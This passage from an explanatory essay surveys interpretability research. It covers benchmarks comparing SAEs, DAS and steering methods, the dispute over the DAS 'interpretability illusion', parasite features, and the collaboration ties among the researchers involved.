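The three benchmarks may favour their creators' own methods. Geiger, who co-invented DAS and helped develop ReFT, is an author of all three. RAVEL and AxBench each introduced a new method from the same team, and that method did well. Even without meaning to favour its own work, a team tends to design tests around the problems it has been trying to solve.

Still, the authors' interests don't explain the results very well. AxBench's designers reported that prompting beat their own method. MIB's team included Mueller, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who had earlier developed a way of building circuits from SAE features and had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail. *PLOT* (2026), a paper about a faster way to locate variables, reported the same ranking. On MIB's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2 2B, DAS was the most accurate method, and masking scored 0.857 with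 PCA and 0.756 with SAE features.

Labels are a more serious problem. DAS and ReFT-r1 learn from examples of the concept they have to find, while an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a concept. This probably explains much of the gap between SAEs and DAS. It can't explain the gap between SAEs and plain neurons on MIB, because an optimiser used labelled swaps to learn which units to select for both, and only the units differed. Labels also don't guarantee success, since linear probes had them on AxBench and still steered worse than SAEs.

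Geiger and Geva helped to develop a method, presented in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), that divides a model's internal states into regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. Like SAEs, it learns features without concept labels. With the same kind of masking, it beat SAEs on all eight comparisons from MIB. On Gemma, for example, it scored 85.7% against 71.7% for a city's continent and 80.2% against 64.9% for multiple choice. It even beat DAS on the continent variable, where DAS scored 84.2%.

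Shafran and colleagues ran their own method on MIB's validation questions but copied the other scores from the original paper, so the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. Most of the margins over SAEs are large, though. The SAEs' weak scores seem to come at least partly from the SAE method itself, or from the SAEs available, rather than from learning without labels.

### The replies on steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) made a stronger case against AxBench in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, arguing that Wu and colleagues had picked the wrong features. All three had also worked on MIB, so this was partly a disagreement among collaborators.

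They distinguished features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. A feature rarely does both. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model kept repeating "school". Amplifying a feature that promotes words about hair made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To find features of the second type, they amplified each feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured whether the associated words became more likely.

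After they discarded features that failed this check, SAEs scored 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401, so the selected SAE features came close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and scored higher at layer 31.

Only part of the improvement came from selection. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov repeated the original experiment without discarding any features, they already got 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent AI judge caused the difference from the original scores. Selection then multiplied these scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. It also removed the concepts whose features didn't work, while ReFT-r1's average included all 500 concepts.

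A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering on several of the sites worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved, perhaps because the topics were simpler, and still outperformed steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

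*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds evidence that feature selection matters. Across several steering methods and tasks, the features most highly correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

AxBench evidently understated what a well-chosen SAE feature can do. But SAE steering did not match prompting in either reply, and both replies measured only features that had passed a filter. If someone needs to steer a model towards an arbitrary concept, there may be no good feature for it.

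AxBench's overall ranking of steering methods has held up. Shafran and colleagues steered Gemma-2 2B with the centres of their regions and scored roughly twice the SAE median, but ReFT-r1 and prompting still did better.

### What has happened on MIB since

MIB has a public leaderboard with hidden test questions, and BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used it for a contest in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Combining several existing methods worked well, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. Neither approach did best on both of MIB's scores.

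Researchers kept using the circuit track in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a new way of calculating gradients and reports the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the track to individual neurons and SAE features.

A single team submitted the contest's only entries for causal variables, two extensions of DAS, and nobody entered a new SAE method. Both extensions pass the features through a non-linear function during training. On Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler one raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. It did not improve on DAS for the carry-the-one variable, scoring 53% against 54%.

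Arad and colleagues advise caution about these gains. Other researchers have shown that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. The simpler extension is less flexible and scored about as well as the more complex one, which is mildly reassuring. Arad and colleagues still want further controls before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about the model.

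## How is the network tied to the rest of mechanistic interpretability?

The network is tied to the rest of mechanistic interpretability mostly through people who test each other's methods, criticise them in print and often write papers together. The clearest case is a dispute in which Geiger ended up as an author on both sides. It began in November 2023, over whether DAS can find a variable that a neural network doesn't actually use.

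### How a swap can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a swap along a learned direction can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a tiny network that has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. Units h₁ and h₃ copy the input, and h₂ is always zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect on it, and h₂ would affect it only if something changed h₂ from zero.

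Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in values from a run on 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. But swapping the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. This swap turns part of the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in h₂, which does affect the output but is 0 in both original runs. The output alone therefore can't distinguish this swap from copying h₃.

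Language models have many dimensions in which such accidents can occur. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer (one of the two main types of component) has 3,072 internal dimensions, and the next step compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the Mary and John task that MIB later used, where the model must supply the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name comes first, both in an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

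| What the researchers swapped | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and swapping the whole layer had no useful effect. Even after Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original. But in the residual stream, DAS seemed to find a variable that the model really uses. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommended running DAS there, where information can't bypass the swap, and backing up the result with other evidence.

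### The reply from Stanford and the group

Two months later, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Six of the seven authors were at Stanford, and Geiger listed the group as his affiliation.

Their main argument is geometric. Changing the input moves a network's internal state in many directions, some of which don't affect later steps. A direction that truly carries a variable usually lies partly along these, so removing that part may eliminate much of its effect.

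They illustrate this with h₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues had presented as the right answer. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also be an illusion by that test.

However, the result changes if the shortened vector is rescaled to length 1 before the swap, as Makelov and colleagues do. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but claim that it makes h₃ look worse, which is wrong in this example. The misleading diagonal also passes, because its relevant part points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, which leaves the geometric argument without support from this example.

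Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model answers 91.6% of the original questions correctly. They saw this as a failure to find anything, since their own experiments on Alpaca had reached an IIA of about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

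The reply is persuasive on the names task, because few researchers would report an IIA of 4.2% as a discovery, but it is weaker on factual recall. In the larger GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that did replace one fact with another, such as making the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the ignored part of each direction. But they fitted these directions to individual pairs of facts, and a search with so little data can succeed by accident much more easily.

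Both sides think the phenomenon is probably common, but they disagree about what to call it, which depends on what counts as a real part of a network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the misleading direction in their toy network looks faithful if one rotates the coordinates. In language models, though, they treat layers as natural units because different components do different jobs. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a hidden variable whose effects happen to cancel out. The experiment with random weights supports them, because it shows that a layer that has learned nothing can still contain such a direction. Finding one therefore reveals little about what the model has learned.

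### Geiger on both sides

In the 2023 preprint of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda thank Geiger for feedback, "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative", and help with writing parts of the paper. Geiger is the third of four authors on the version published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). He is still thanked in that version, so perhaps nobody updated the acknowledgements after he joined. It is unclear when he joined. An undated copy of his CV lists the reply but not the ICLR paper, though the list may have been incomplete.

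The main results are the same in both versions. The published introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which is close to the complaint in the reply about how Makelov and colleagues had trained DAS. The toy network moved to an appendix, and the main text no longer includes the long defence of the word "illusion", although the word is still in the title. Geiger may have encouraged the extra caution, but the cuts could equally be due to the conference's page limit.

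People on the two sides of this dispute knew each other. Nanda, who had the original idea for the criticism and supervised it, also wrote a 2023 paper with Geiger, Curt Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth on how language models represent sentiment linearly, as directions in their internal states. Tigges, Hollinsworth and Potts all gave feedback on the criticism.

### Flexible maps and parasite features

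DAS only rotates a network's internal state before each swap. In 2025 Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel objected more generally that if researchers may use any reversible transformation, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm, so the match reveals nothing about the network.

Allowing only rotations avoids that extreme, but it could miss variables that a neural network stores in a more complicated form. Some of the evidence for such variables comes from these collaborators. In 2024, Róbert Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger found that recurrent neural networks can store sequences in non-linear representations.

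One response is to require tests of robustness and generalisation as well as a high IIA. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing call for such tests, in which it includes Geiger, Harding and Icard's 2025 paper and a blog post by Potts on sceptical views of interpretability. The Alpaca study had already used such tests.

*Parasite Features* brings the problem much closer to ordinary DAS. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. In a simplified version of the main example, a model uses a plural verb when a coordinate s is above zero and a singular verb when it is below. An extra neuron g encodes the subject's gender but has no effect on later layers. Let (g, s) be (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal g = s with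 that of "the woman" gives (0, 1). Because s is now above zero, the verb changes from "is" to "are". A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map can always create such a link if the inputs form two sufficiently tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations alone had a limited effect, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates let them make gender control verb number across many layers of Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

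Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so a more worrying case is the carry-the-one variable from MIB. If a researcher swaps the carry from 18+11 into 27+64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. With the same kind of map, Sutter and colleagues got this result in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. They then moved the model's state around the two-dimensional plane the map had found. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10.

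Two further results suggest that the model doesn't normally connect these directions. Sutter and colleagues could use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a step in addition. When they removed both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may also represent the carry elsewhere, in a non-linear form.

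Sutter and colleagues regard the illusion from 2023 as a special case of a parasite feature. The 2024 reply doesn't answer the broader problem, because a parasite feature doesn't need a direction that the model ignores. Both directions can have real uses, as long as those uses are unrelated. The weakness is that Sutter and colleagues define "unrelated" only informally. For gender and verb number, the rules of grammar are enough to decide whether the uses are unrelated. For the carry, the answer depends on how one interprets the geometry and the removal test.

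Here too the critics have ties to the people they criticise. They thank Geiger for discussions, and two of them, Sasha Boguraev and Kyle Mahowald, had published a study of English grammar with Potts in 2025. The score the critics used for the gender test comes from a paper by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts. Goodman and Potts had each worked with Satchel Grant on papers that use linear maps more flexible than rotations. The paper with Potts warns that swaps can push a network into states it wouldn't normally reach, and separates harmless cases from harmful ones.

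### Finding where an explanation holds

In recent work with Li and colleagues, Geiger is also wary of relying on a single IIA score. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

In their test with the formula "(A and B) or C", the location that tracked only C had an IIA of about 0.78, which concealed two such groups. If A, B and C are each true half the time, such a location should score about 0.81, close to the observed figure. The failures come from swaps between inputs where "A and B" is true and inputs where it is false. Swaps within either group succeed, because the answer is just C when "A and B" is false for both inputs and always true when it is true for both.

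Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on a location that seemed to hold "A and B", and found that A was a separate variable. They also concluded that the model computes the formula as written rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Both versions give the same answers, so an ordinary accuracy test could not tell them apart.

The method also reproduced a finding by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger about how language models retrieve entities. A prompt contains descriptions of several groups, each made up of, for example, a person, a container and a drink, followed by a question such as who filled the cup. One hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the right group and retrieves the answer from there. The three researchers had found that this mechanism works well for groups near the beginning or end of the list, but much less well for those in the middle.

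Li and colleagues repeated the test with ten groups on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answered over 98% of the questions correctly. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The procedure, which did not use the positions, put most questions about the first three groups and the last group in one set and most of the others in a second. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used SAE features reached 98%, a better result than SAEs had achieved on the benchmarks.

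Li and colleagues were more critical of multi-task DAS, the best method on RAVEL. When they trained it to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, its IIA was only 14.3%. Swaps worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but mostly failed between languages. Swapping between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so those successes show little. The method apparently preserved the other attributes by leaving out most of the information about language.

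### Which ties lasted

That paper has five authors, four of them at Stanford, including Icard, who, like Geva, has kept working with Geiger since the move to Goodfire. Li and colleagues thank Zhengxuan Wu for "extensive guidance" early in the project and Amir Zur for comments on drafts. Goodman and Geiger also wrote a 2026 paper on steering with 14 others.

Geiger has also kept working with members of the MIB team. Tal Haklay has written at least three papers with him in 2026, and Nikhil Prakash, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov have worked with him on how language models keep track of what characters believe.

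*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), is a much looser connection. Its 29 authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and MIT. Geva, Bau and Nanda are among them, as is Geiger, who is listed under the group's name, but none of the regular Stanford coauthors are. Geiger's inclusion shows how widely known he was in the field, but not that he worked closely with most of the others.

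Some of the Stanford researchers have their own outside ties. In 2023, before the Pr(Ai)²R Group existed, Arora wrote a paper with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and two others on path patching, which traces effects along particular connections in a network. Arora and Wu later worked with Transluce, also without Geiger.
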